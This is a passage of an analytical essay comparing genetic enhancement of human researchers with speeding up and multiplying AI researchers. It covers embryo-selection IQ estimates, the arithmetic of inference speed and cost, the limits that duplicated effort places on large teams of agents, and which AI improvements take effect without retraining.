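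The estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of s. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points and calculated a maximum gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that extends their work, considers only what common single-letter differences in DNA could predict and gets an upper bound of 9 points. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, modelled the scores then available and found a gain of about 2.5 points.

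Companies now sell embryo selection. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that Nucleus Genomics charges about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF, to score up to 20 embryos. In autumn 2026 the company announced a model that it said could find a 14-point IQ gap between embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* puts the projected gap at 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. If the scores are distributed symmetrically, the best would be about 7 points above the average, which is what parents could expect from an embryo chosen at random. Komando cites an outside analysis that puts the advantage closer to 5. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy*, cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report of three or four points from models that explained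 only 5 to 10% of the differences in cognitive ability.

Polygenic scores seem to have improved since 2019, though Nucleus's figure is a projection. Researchers can test a score on grown siblings by checking whether the sibling with the higher score also does better on an IQ test. They can't yet test adults who were selected as embryos, because no such adults exist. Astral Codex Ten dates the announcement of the first polygenically selected baby to 2021.

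Medical organizations object even to using these scores to avoid disease. The fertility doctors' association ASRM, in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), says clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening as a clinical service and that choosing traits such as intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Most of the data come from adults of Western European descent, so the scores may work less well for other people. A gene that helps with one trait may be harmful in other ways, and today's embryos will grow up in a different environment from the adults studied. Many IVF cycles also produce too few embryos for ranking to matter much. ACMG's *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection*, a statement from American medical geneticists, finds only a limited number of published studies that support the practice.

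Some of these objections concern safety and ethics, and a small average gain in IQ could still be real. But a gain of seven points, less than half a standard deviation, is too small to predict much about any particular child. A selected child could easily turn out less intelligent than an unselected sibling would have been.

### Several generations in a dish

The supply of eggs limits how many embryos a couple can choose from. In vitro gametogenesis, growing eggs or sperm from other body cells, could remove that limit. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another embryo-testing company, considers the technique a priority for this reason. Choosing from a hundred embryos, with the spread that Nucleus's figures imply, would raise the gain from about 7 points to nearly 12.

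Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more radical use of the technique. A laboratory would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones and grow those into eggs and sperm. It would then combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process. Nobody would be born until the last round. They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten could add at most 65 IQ points, and ten rounds at most 130, though diminishing returns would reduce both figures. Scientists have grown working eggs from stem cells in mice, but repeated selection in people is still a proposal.

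The larger estimates, for several rounds, are more doubtful than those for a single round. Geneticists fit their scores to data from ordinary people, and after several rounds the embryos would have combinations of genes that no living person has. A genetic difference that adds a fraction of an IQ point in the general population might have no effect in such an embryo, or might do damage. It is also unclear what an IQ of 230 would mean, because the scale compares people with one another and there is nobody at that level to compare with.

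Repeated embryo selection would shorten the human loop less than it seems to. If each round took six months, the laboratory could finish five in two and a half years, but the embryos couldn't help improve the scores or the laboratory's methods during that time. The scientists running the fifth round would be no more intelligent than they were in the first. The process would produce one large improvement at the end, and the resulting children would have to grow up before they could contribute to the research.

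### Four rounds in a century

A selected embryo needs roughly 25 years to become a working researcher. Pregnancy and childhood take most of that, and a degree and some research training take the rest. The baby announced in 2021 would be ready in the mid-2040s. If each generation of researchers improved the method and used it on the next, four rounds would take about a century.

If each round adds 7 points and the gains don't diminish, the fourth selected generation would score 28 points higher than the last unselected generation. That is a large difference, but about the same as the rise in test scores during the last century, which happened without any selection.

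If an AI developer produces a better model every six months, it produces 50 generations of models in the 25 years it takes a child to grow up and become a researcher. To keep pace, each generation of improved humans would have to bring 50 times as much progress as each new model.

Yudkowsky's calculation reached infinite speed in a finite time because every doubling halved the wait for the next one. Human generations would not shorten in this way, because a more intelligent child might finish university a few years early but would still have to grow up. If each generation were 25% more productive at research than the last, productivity would rise by a factor of 2.4 per century, which is exponential growth at 0.9% a year. Larger gains in later generations would speed up this growth, but each generation would still take about 25 years.

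### A slower human loop

A self-improvement loop through human biology is still possible. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, argues that editing the genes of embryos tightens the feedback between cultural and biological evolution. People with better brains could discover more about genetics and use what they learned to give their children better brains still. Yudkowsky was right that nobody in recorded history could do this, but the reason was that they lacked the technology.

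Editing is more direct than selection because it can add a version of a gene that neither parent has. Making a baby this way is illegal, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026). Stein reports on Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company is working on genes that cause disease. Intelligence is a much harder target because it depends on thousands of genetic differences with tiny effects, and an editor would have to change many of them safely to raise it much.

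The case for enhancement is stronger than the average gain suggests, because a modest rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone's score rose by 7 points, about one in 180 would, which is four times as many. This could matter a lot if a small number of exceptional researchers make most of the important discoveries. But raising scores this widely would require nearly all parents to use IVF, and Komando puts the share of American babies conceived that way at about 2%. If only those families selected embryos, and were otherwise typical, the number of people above 145 would grow by about 6%.

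Faster, Please! reports that some of the movement's supporters also hope more intelligent people will be better at managing AI safely. People born from embryos selected in 2026 won't be old enough to work as researchers until the early 2050s. Until then, present-day scientists can keep improving the scores, perhaps with AI's help, so later embryos could benefit sooner than a strict 25-year cycle implies. But those gains would come from outside the human loop, which would still take 25 years.

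Most of the contrast between humans and AI is therefore a matter of speed and ease. Genetic improvements reach only the next generation, but this is not unique to humans, since AI developers also replace old models with new ones. The strongest candidates for a difference in kind are serial speed and copying. Embryo selection would not make a person think a hundred times as fast. Nobody can copy a trained human mind either, short of uploading it, and even identical twins, who start with the same genes, have to learn separately.

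## Running one AI faster

An AI's serial speed, meaning how fast one copy completes steps that must be done in order, can rise without any change to its weights. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as usual on chips made by Cerebras. Such a large jump is unusual because faster arithmetic removes only some of the delays in producing a token.

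### How a model produces a token

A model's weights are arranged in a stack of layers. To produce a token, the chips convert the latest token into a list of numbers and pass it through the layers in order. Each layer adds information from the earlier text, multiplies the list by large tables of weights and passes the result on. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a program picks one according to these probabilities. The process then starts again from the first layer, because each token depends on the one before it.

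*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil 2025) gives formulas for how long a model takes to produce each token. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. For every new token, a chip has to move all of them from its memory to its arithmetic circuits. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so this takes 42 milliseconds. (An H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so in practice at least two would share the job.) The arithmetic requires about two operations per weight, which takes only 0.14 milliseconds at 10^15 operations per second, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

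AI companies put this idle time to use by serving many users together. Once the chip has fetched a table of weights, it can apply them to hundreds of separate conversations before fetching the next. For a chip that serves b users at once,

time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C,

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory speed and C the arithmetic speed. The larger term sets the pace because the chip can read and calculate at the same time. On an H100 with two-byte weights, the two terms are equal at about 300 users. Up to that number, extra users slow nobody down and every token gets cheaper. Beyond it, everyone waits longer.

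This formula only works for short conversations. The chips also keep a store of numbers about each conversation so that they don't have to reprocess the earlier text, and they read that store for every new token. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, needs a 36-gigabyte store for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, but all users share them, while each user needs a separate store. With more than about seven such users, the chips spend longer reading the stores than reading the weights. An automated researcher working through a large body of code would often have conversations this long, so it would run more slowly or cost more than a chatbot that answers short questions.

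### Dividing the work among chips

Splitting the weights among more chips leaves each chip with less to read, but the chips must then combine their partial results before starting the next step. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and needs about four of these exchanges per layer, or about 320 per token. Each exchange takes only a few millionths of a second, but it takes longer with more chips.

With Erdil's assumptions for this model, the time per token in milliseconds on G chips is roughly

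0.64(√G − 1) + 42.4/G.

The first term is the time spent on communication, and the second is the time spent on reading. With 26 chips, these take 2.6 and 1.6 milliseconds, and the model produces about 235 tokens per second, the highest speed for any number of chips. With 104 chips, reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds but communication takes 5.9, and the speed falls to about 160 tokens per second. So even a developer with unlimited money can't make one copy as fast as it likes by adding chips. Erdil's full model includes further delays and gives lower speeds, but the speed still peaks and then falls as chips are added.

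### Ways to speed up a copy

Faster memory helps less than one would expect from the 42-millisecond figure, because the chips still have to communicate. Erdil estimates that doubling memory speed cuts the time per token by at most 20% in short conversations. Chips made by Groq, for example, read their memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 does, yet in 2024 Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the fastest company using Nvidia chips.

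Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of fast memory right next to its arithmetic circuits (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). The model's weights stay in this memory, and the list of numbers for each token moves from wafer to wafer. This avoids most of the reading from separate memory chips that slows down an H100.

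Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 also halves the weight data the chips have to read, at the risk of slightly worse answers. In Erdil's model, an economical setup for Llama 3 70B generates 83 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a copy about 50% faster and cuts the cost per million tokens by two thirds, from $0.70 to $0.23. Like many improvements to inference, it increases the number of copies a laboratory can afford more than it increases the speed of each copy.

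Speculative decoding lets a large model that normally writes one token at a time produce several in one pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say five, and the large model checks them all together. The check takes little longer than producing a single token because the chips read the large model's weights only once. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails and replaces that one with a token from the large model. The check compares the probabilities that the two models give each token, in a way that ensures the final text has exactly the same probabilities as text the large model writes alone.

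If each drafted token has an 80% chance of passing, a draft of five yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4 tokens for each pass of the large model. The actual speedup is smaller because drafting also takes time. Erdil finds that, at the same cost per token, speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B about two thirds faster and doubles the speed of a version with 405 billion weights. Few other techniques can use idle arithmetic capacity to speed up serial work.

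A smaller model with the same skill would also be faster. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model a quarter the size runs about twice as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this well: at their fastest, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Developers often keep the sizes of recent models secret, so it is hard to tell how much faster those models have become by being smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the model nearly matches the larger GPT-6 Astra on coding and office work at a fifth of the price. The lower price suggests that Sol needs much less computing, but it could have other causes.

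Finally, a model can take fewer steps. Current models usually reason at length in writing before they answer. A model that reaches the same answer with half as many tokens finishes in half the time on the same chips. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, beat the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points in one comparison while using 48% fewer tokens. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes on a computer-use task and succeeded 73% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded 66% of the time.

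New models don't always cost less per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 but cost 20% more per task, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by 75%. Developers can use a gain in efficiency to get the same answer sooner or a better answer in the same time, and they often choose the better answer.

### What speed costs

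A chip shared by many copies does far more work in total than a chip that serves one, but each copy runs more slowly. In Erdil's figures for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, an economical setup uses 54 H100 chips to serve 247 users at 116 tokens per second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. The fastest setup for a single user dedicates 14 chips to that user and reaches 215 tokens per second. At Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, those tokens cost about $36 per million, which is more than 30 times the price for less than twice the speed.

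Few customers would go to that extreme, and smaller speedups cost much less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a standard price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest generally available model. A fast mode costs $80 and runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic recommends fast mode for work such as live debugging, where a person is waiting, and standard mode for long tasks that the AI does by itself.

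Speed was more expensive at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that the fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speedup. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to what it costs Anthropic to run the model faster.

A fast copy of Claude Fable 5.2 can write 2.5 times as many tokens in an hour as a standard copy, and each token costs twice as much, so an hour of its work costs five times as much. For the same money, a laboratory could run five standard copies, which would together write twice as many tokens as the fast one.

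### AI speeds in 2026 and human speeds

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69 tokens per second, depending on its settings. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. Smaller models can be much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) put Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 in June, and Mercury 2, from the start-up Inception, at 1,075. Mercury 2 works on many tokens at once instead of one after another. OpenAI reports up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode.

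A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so we can compare these speeds with human ones. Zheng and Meister's typist copied text at 120 words a minute, and an adult reads silently at around 240.

| | Words per minute | Time for 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Typist copying a text | 120 | 42 minutes |
| Adult reading silently | 240 | 21 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 writing | 2,400 | 2 minutes |
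| Claude Fable 5.1 writing | 3,100 | 1.6 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writing in Ultrafast mode | 34,000 | 9 seconds |

Fable 5.1 writes about 26 times as fast as the typist types and 13 times as fast as most people read. The gap in reading speed is even larger. A model has to write its tokens one by one, but the chips can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel, so a model usually reads a long document much faster than it could write one.

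This doesn't mean that an AI does research 26 times as fast as a person. Much of what it writes is reasoning, and a lot of that may lead nowhere. Suppose a person solves a problem in an hour, most of it spent in silent thought that typing speed doesn't measure, and the model writes 100,000 tokens to solve the same problem. At 69 tokens per second, the model takes 24 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast as the person. At 750 tokens per second, it takes a little over two minutes and is 27 times as fast.

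The AI also spends time searching for files, running programs and waiting for the results, and faster token generation shortens none of these. Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol in both modes on GDPval, a set of tasks from office jobs. Er reports that Ultrafast mode finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast as standard mode with no loss of quality. If tokens came 14 times as fast, about 12% of the original time went on things other than generating them, and those now take up nearly two thirds of the remaining time. Even infinitely fast token generation would then make these tasks less than nine times as fast.

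For that reason, time per task is often a better measure than tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* estimates this time by dividing the number of tokens a model writes for a task by its speed, so a model that reasons at length loses some of the benefit of fast chips. The fastest models in late 2026 were small ones set to reason as little as possible. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.6 minutes per task and GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 1.1. The estimate leaves out the time that programs take to run.

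### When one fast copy beats several slow ones

Suppose an AI is looking for a bug in a training program. It reads an error message, guesses the cause, changes the code and runs it again, and what it tries next depends on the result. Five copies could test five guesses at once, but they can't start the tenth round until they see the results of the ninth. A copy that thinks 2.5 times as fast finishes the thinking in each round sooner.

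Anthropic's prices let us compare one fast copy with five standard copies. Take a job that keeps one standard copy busy for ten hours, all of it spent generating tokens. The fast copy needs four hours. If five standard copies can divide a share p of the job perfectly and one of them has to do the rest alone, they need 10(1 − 0.8p) hours. They finish before the fast copy only if p is more than three quarters. They cost half as much, since they write the same number of tokens at half the price per token. A laboratory in a hurry would choose the fast copy for most jobs that are hard to divide, and the standard copies for jobs such as testing a thousand independent settings.

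The fast copy is also more flexible, because it can do independent tasks one after another, while slow copies can't split up a chain of steps that depend on each other. So if both options produced as many tokens for the same money, one fast copy would be at least as good as several slow ones, apart from any benefit of having several different attempts at once. In practice, running a copy faster usually reduces total output.

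Experiments also have long chains of steps. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes a technological advance such as faster chips.

OpenAI says its researchers often launch a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With Ultrafast mode, the company expects to fit several rounds into one working day. Researchers could then use the morning's results to choose the afternoon's experiments, which a larger overnight batch wouldn't let them do. This works only if the AI's own thinking takes up most of the night, because Ultrafast mode doesn't shorten the time spent on training.

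### Why new chips add more capacity than speed

Until the mid-2000s, chip makers increased serial speed by raising the clock rate, the number of cycles a processor goes through per second. Then the heat from faster chips became too hard to remove. Intel's fastest desktop processors in 2004 ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second, while an H100 runs at about 2 billion. The H100 is far more powerful because it does many thousands of calculations in each cycle. Most of the progress since the mid-2000s has come from doing more calculations in parallel, which does little to speed up a step that has to wait for the previous one.

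Erdil calculates the highest speed at which three generations of Nvidia chips could run one copy of Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and no speculative decoding. The V100, released in 2017, reaches 105 tokens per second, the A100 of 2020 reaches 132 and the H100 of 2022 reaches 152. Five years of chip development therefore made one copy only 45% faster. But reaching the top speed takes 102 V100s and only 24 H100s, so a laboratory that replaced 102 V100s with as many H100s could run four copies where it had run one.

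Erdil finds that, at a fixed cost per token, speed rises by about 25% with each generation. If a generation lasts two and a half years, speed doubles about every eight years, compared with every 18 months in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. Most of the improvement goes into running more copies.

A different chip design can beat the trend by a wide margin. Cerebras's wafers added more speed to GPT-5.6 Sol in one step than three generations of Nvidia chips added to Llama. But the wafers are scarce. OpenAI opened Ultrafast mode to a small group of customers and said it would admit more as capacity grew. An AI developer that wanted to run all its automated researchers this fast would first need many more wafers, but it could use ordinary chips to run more copies at normal speed immediately.

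## Running more copies

More efficient software can give a laboratory more automated researchers as well as faster ones. If tasks take half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the laboratory can start the extra ones that day. A human staff can't grow that quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts OpenAI's staff growth at about 2.3-fold a year, which is very fast for a company but still means that each doubling takes ten months.

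### From chips to researchers

Erdil's economical setup for DeepSeek-V3 used 54 H100 chips to serve 247 users at 116 tokens per second each. A laboratory with 100,000 of these chips could run about 1,850 such groups, or 457,000 copies of the model, which would together write 53 million tokens per second. It could run fewer copies if each had to keep a large body of code in memory. DeepSeek-V3 isn't good enough to replace a researcher, but the same arithmetic applies to a better model.

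The number of human researchers these copies could replace depends mainly on how many tokens the model needs to do an hour of human work. The copies also work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40.

| Tokens needed to match one hour of human research | Full-time researchers the chips could replace |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 million |
| 1 million | 800,000 |
| 10 million | 80,000 |
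| 100 million | 8,000 |

Halving either the computing needed per token or the number of tokens needed for the same work doubles every number in the right-hand column.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second.

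A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because the training program must also work out how to change each weight. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 1.7 million tokens per second. If the chips were equally efficient at running the finished model, they could process 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for about 390,000 copies at ten words per second. The real number would be smaller, because chips leave more of their arithmetic circuits idle when they generate text.

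Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years if developers used efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones. They guessed that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did research on AI software, most of whom didn't work on the most advanced systems. They therefore concluded that soon after AI could do all AI research, developers would be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there were leading human researchers.

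Eth and Davidson also described a case in which this conclusion would fail at first. The earliest AI able to do the whole job might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts. They expected inference to need less compute soon afterwards, so it matters how quickly that happens.

### How fast inference gets cheaper

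Developers rarely publish how much computing their models use, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, inferred the trend from prices. They used archived web pages to find the lowest price per token anyone charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They then calculated the cost of the whole GPQA Diamond test, a set of graduate-level science questions, by multiplying that price by the number of tokens the model used. A model with half the price per token therefore didn't count as cheaper if it used twice as many tokens.

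Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They also analysed open-weight models separately. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. For these models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

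If the number of copies that a fixed stock of chips can run grows 3.22-fold each year, a laboratory running 1,000 copies could run about 3,200 after one year and about 10,000 after two. The number would double about every seven months.

The estimate rests on just 35 price records, and its 90% confidence interval is wide, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which means a doubling time of four to 19 months. The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all 72 open-weight records, the cost after the hardware adjustment didn't fall at all and may have risen slightly. They prefer the restricted sample because buyers tend to choose the cheapest model that is good enough. That seems reasonable, but the estimate still deserves caution because it depends so much on the sample.

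The hardware adjustment is also slightly off, because they assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. In the source they cite, performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which means costs fall by only about 23%. Correcting this would raise the estimate from 3.2 to about 3.5. The rate also depends on the score. Among all models, open or not, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The rate for research may be closer to one end of that range than the other, or research may not resemble a science test at all.

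*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines the 1.17 figure with three estimates of training efficiency, which measure a different quantity but cover about a decade and count operations directly. It gives the price-based figure half the weight and arrives at 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold a year. In newer data from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, almost fourfold a year. These are raw prices, so the decline includes cheaper hardware, thinner profit margins and changes in which models were on sale, which makes it a weaker measure of computing per task than the older study's.

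Some forecasts assume faster growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same budget could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little over a year. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, so part of that growth comes from buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips and efficiency rising 3.2-fold a year, an 18-fold increase would take about two and a half years. If the first automated researchers need a thousand times as much thinking time as a human expert, closing that gap would take six years at this pace. Eth and Davidson's "soon" therefore depends on automated researchers speeding up progress well before the gap closes.

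All these rates apply to a fixed level of skill. The best models have become more expensive to run because they are larger and reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. A laboratory that always switches to the newest model may therefore end up with fewer but better copies.

### Duplicated work

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Growth models represent this with a duplication parameter, λ. If the number of researchers working at the same time rises by a factor of n, the rate of progress rises by a factor of n^λ. A hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5. Ideas may also get harder to find as a field advances, a separate effect that would slow down a team even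 if its size never changed.

Trammell explains that a factory with twice as much of every input can make twice as many goods by repeating what it already does. But if two research teams do the same work, the second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if someone can find different useful tasks for them and combine the results.

Trammell thinks a λ below 1 doesn't fully capture the problem, because n^λ has no upper limit. Standard models therefore imply that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of engineers at a factory that makes robots, who are trying to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate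 simulator of the production line would help by letting the engineers test many changes at once.

The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which is anything that lets a workforce divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Another example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves using tools such as a code editor. In Trammell's account, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort available or the technology for using it. If a laboratory has a million copies but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing.

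Trammell thinks this limit has seldom held back human research, because tools for working together kept up with the growing number of researchers. But automated researchers could multiply much faster than human ones ever did.

Trammell shows that a laboratory could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to learn from some experiments before they choose the next. Extra copies also don't shorten the serial steps within each experiment.

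Coordination also limits how many researchers can be useful. A million copies would need plans that don't overlap, and each would have to find out what the others had learned. Better tools could raise the limit, but inventing them takes research that has its own bottlenecks.

### How fast the limit rises

Whether the loop explodes then depends partly on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, there is always useful work for the new copies, and the standard models correctly predict whether an explosion happens. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

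This weakens an inference that Eth and Davidson, among others, draw from the history of AI. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, standard models imply that fully automated research would accelerate. Trammell agrees that this evidence is relevant, since slower improvement would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs in either model. But the record comes from a period when there were probably fewer researchers than ways to use them, so it doesn't show what happens when copies become abundant. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and argues only that its timing, and to some extent whether it happens, depends on a quantity that hardly anyone has measured.

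AI teams have some large advantages. Copies have the same weights, can start with the same notes, and can read each other's code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together when automated researchers replace human ones. Copies also presumably won't leave to found a competitor, which would speed up progress considerably according to some growth models.

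Because the copies share weights, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of thinking of the right approach to a problem. If ten copies think independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will find it. If they all think alike, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many there are. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

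In 2026 a team of AI copies is much less varied than a human team of the same size. Trammell thinks developers will eventually reverse this, because a neural network is far easier to change than a brain. For example, developers can train different copies on different material.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If doubling a group's size less than doubles its progress, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from members duplicating each other's work and how much from their having used up the easy improvements and reached harder ones.

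Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran small experiments of this kind in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. They compared one agent with four agents working separately, giving both setups the same total budget. The four agents did no better than the one at improving the training of a small language model, but they did 10% to 21% better on three problems that involved optimizing programs.

The extra agents may still have been useful despite the tie on the training problem. Each of the four had only a quarter of the money, and they could work at the same time, so they might have reached the same result much faster. But agents in these experiments tended to stall well before they had spent their budgets, so by the end neither adding agents nor letting them work longer was helping much.

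Tan and colleagues then tested whether the agents had stalled because the problem had become too hard. They gave agents stuck on a programming-contest problem 30 more attempts each. Those that carried on as before improved their best score by less than 2%. In other runs, the agents restarted with the best solution so far but no memory of their earlier attempts. A single agent then gained 4.5%, and a team of four that could see one another's solutions gained 9.2%, at little more than half the cost of carrying on.

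A fresh start from the same solution helped the agents, so rising difficulty alone hadn't stopped them. Tan and colleagues found that agents with long histories reasoned less and made smaller and smaller edits. Difficulty also played a part. In longer runs on the same problem, the first restart raised the average score by 11.2% and the third by only 1.7%.

In *Agensh* (2026), groups of up to 1,024 agents had six hours to write software that reproduces an existing program. One target was pandoc, which converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. The larger groups had probably moved on to harder parts of the program, so these final scores don't show how much of the shrinking gain came from agents duplicating each other's work.

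The time each group took to reach the same score is more informative, since it keeps the difficulty roughly constant. The software passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check with 128 agents, but not until the 90-minute check with eight. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This is rough because the checks came half an hour apart, so the data fit any speedup greater than twofold, or any λ above 0.25.

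If λ were 0.4 for AI research too, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16 times as fast. But agents reproducing a program know exactly what they have to build, so their work may be easier to divide than research is. The trend from eight agents to 128 also may not continue to a million.

Other experiments support the idea that better ways of organizing agents can raise the limit. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a team of up to nine copies. One copy acts as chief executive and hires the others as specialists. They all have the same weights, communicate through a message board and can read one another's full records. When the researchers put two other models they hadn't trained for teamwork into the same structure, each scored lower on 12 of 16 tests than it did alone.

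The trained teams scored about the same on average as a single agent that wrote the same number of tokens, but took roughly a third of the time. Nine copies that never had to wait for one another could have written those tokens in about a ninth of the time. Teams helped most with work that is easy to divide and didn't help on programming tests.

How agents divide the work can matter, as well as how they communicate. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of organizing agents that try to speed up small programs for AI chips. Agents that shared what they learned and had specialized roles produced programs that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those from agents working independently. They also did better than agents that shared what they learned but had no specialized roles.

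Equipment can also limit the benefit of running more copies. In *ENPIRE* (2026), adding agents greatly reduced the time needed to find a good way to train a robot, but each extra agent came with its own robot. An AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't add equipment with each new copy, so the copies' experiments have to share the same chips.

Mathematics needs much less equipment. According to Zarov and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked at once in the OpenAI group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. We can't tell how many of the 10,000 were needed without results from smaller groups on the same problem.

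## Which improvements reach a running model and which need a new one

If an automated researcher finds a faster way to do the arithmetic behind each token, its developer may be able to install the new code within a day, and every copy will then think faster. If the researcher finds a better way to pretrain language models, its own thinking doesn't change, because its weights came from the old method. Only a new model will have better weights.

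The table shows roughly how long a finished improvement takes to benefit its first researcher, not counting the time needed to discover it.

| Improvement | What changes | What the developer has to redo | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster serving code or lower precision | The programs that run the model, or the rounding of its weights | Tests of speed and quality | Hours to days |
| Better instructions and tools | The text and software around the model | Tests | Hours to days |
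| Post-training, including distillation into a smaller model | Existing weights, adjusted further | A short training run and tests | Days to weeks |
| New architecture or pretraining method | All the weights | Pretraining, post-training, tests and often the serving code | Weeks to months |
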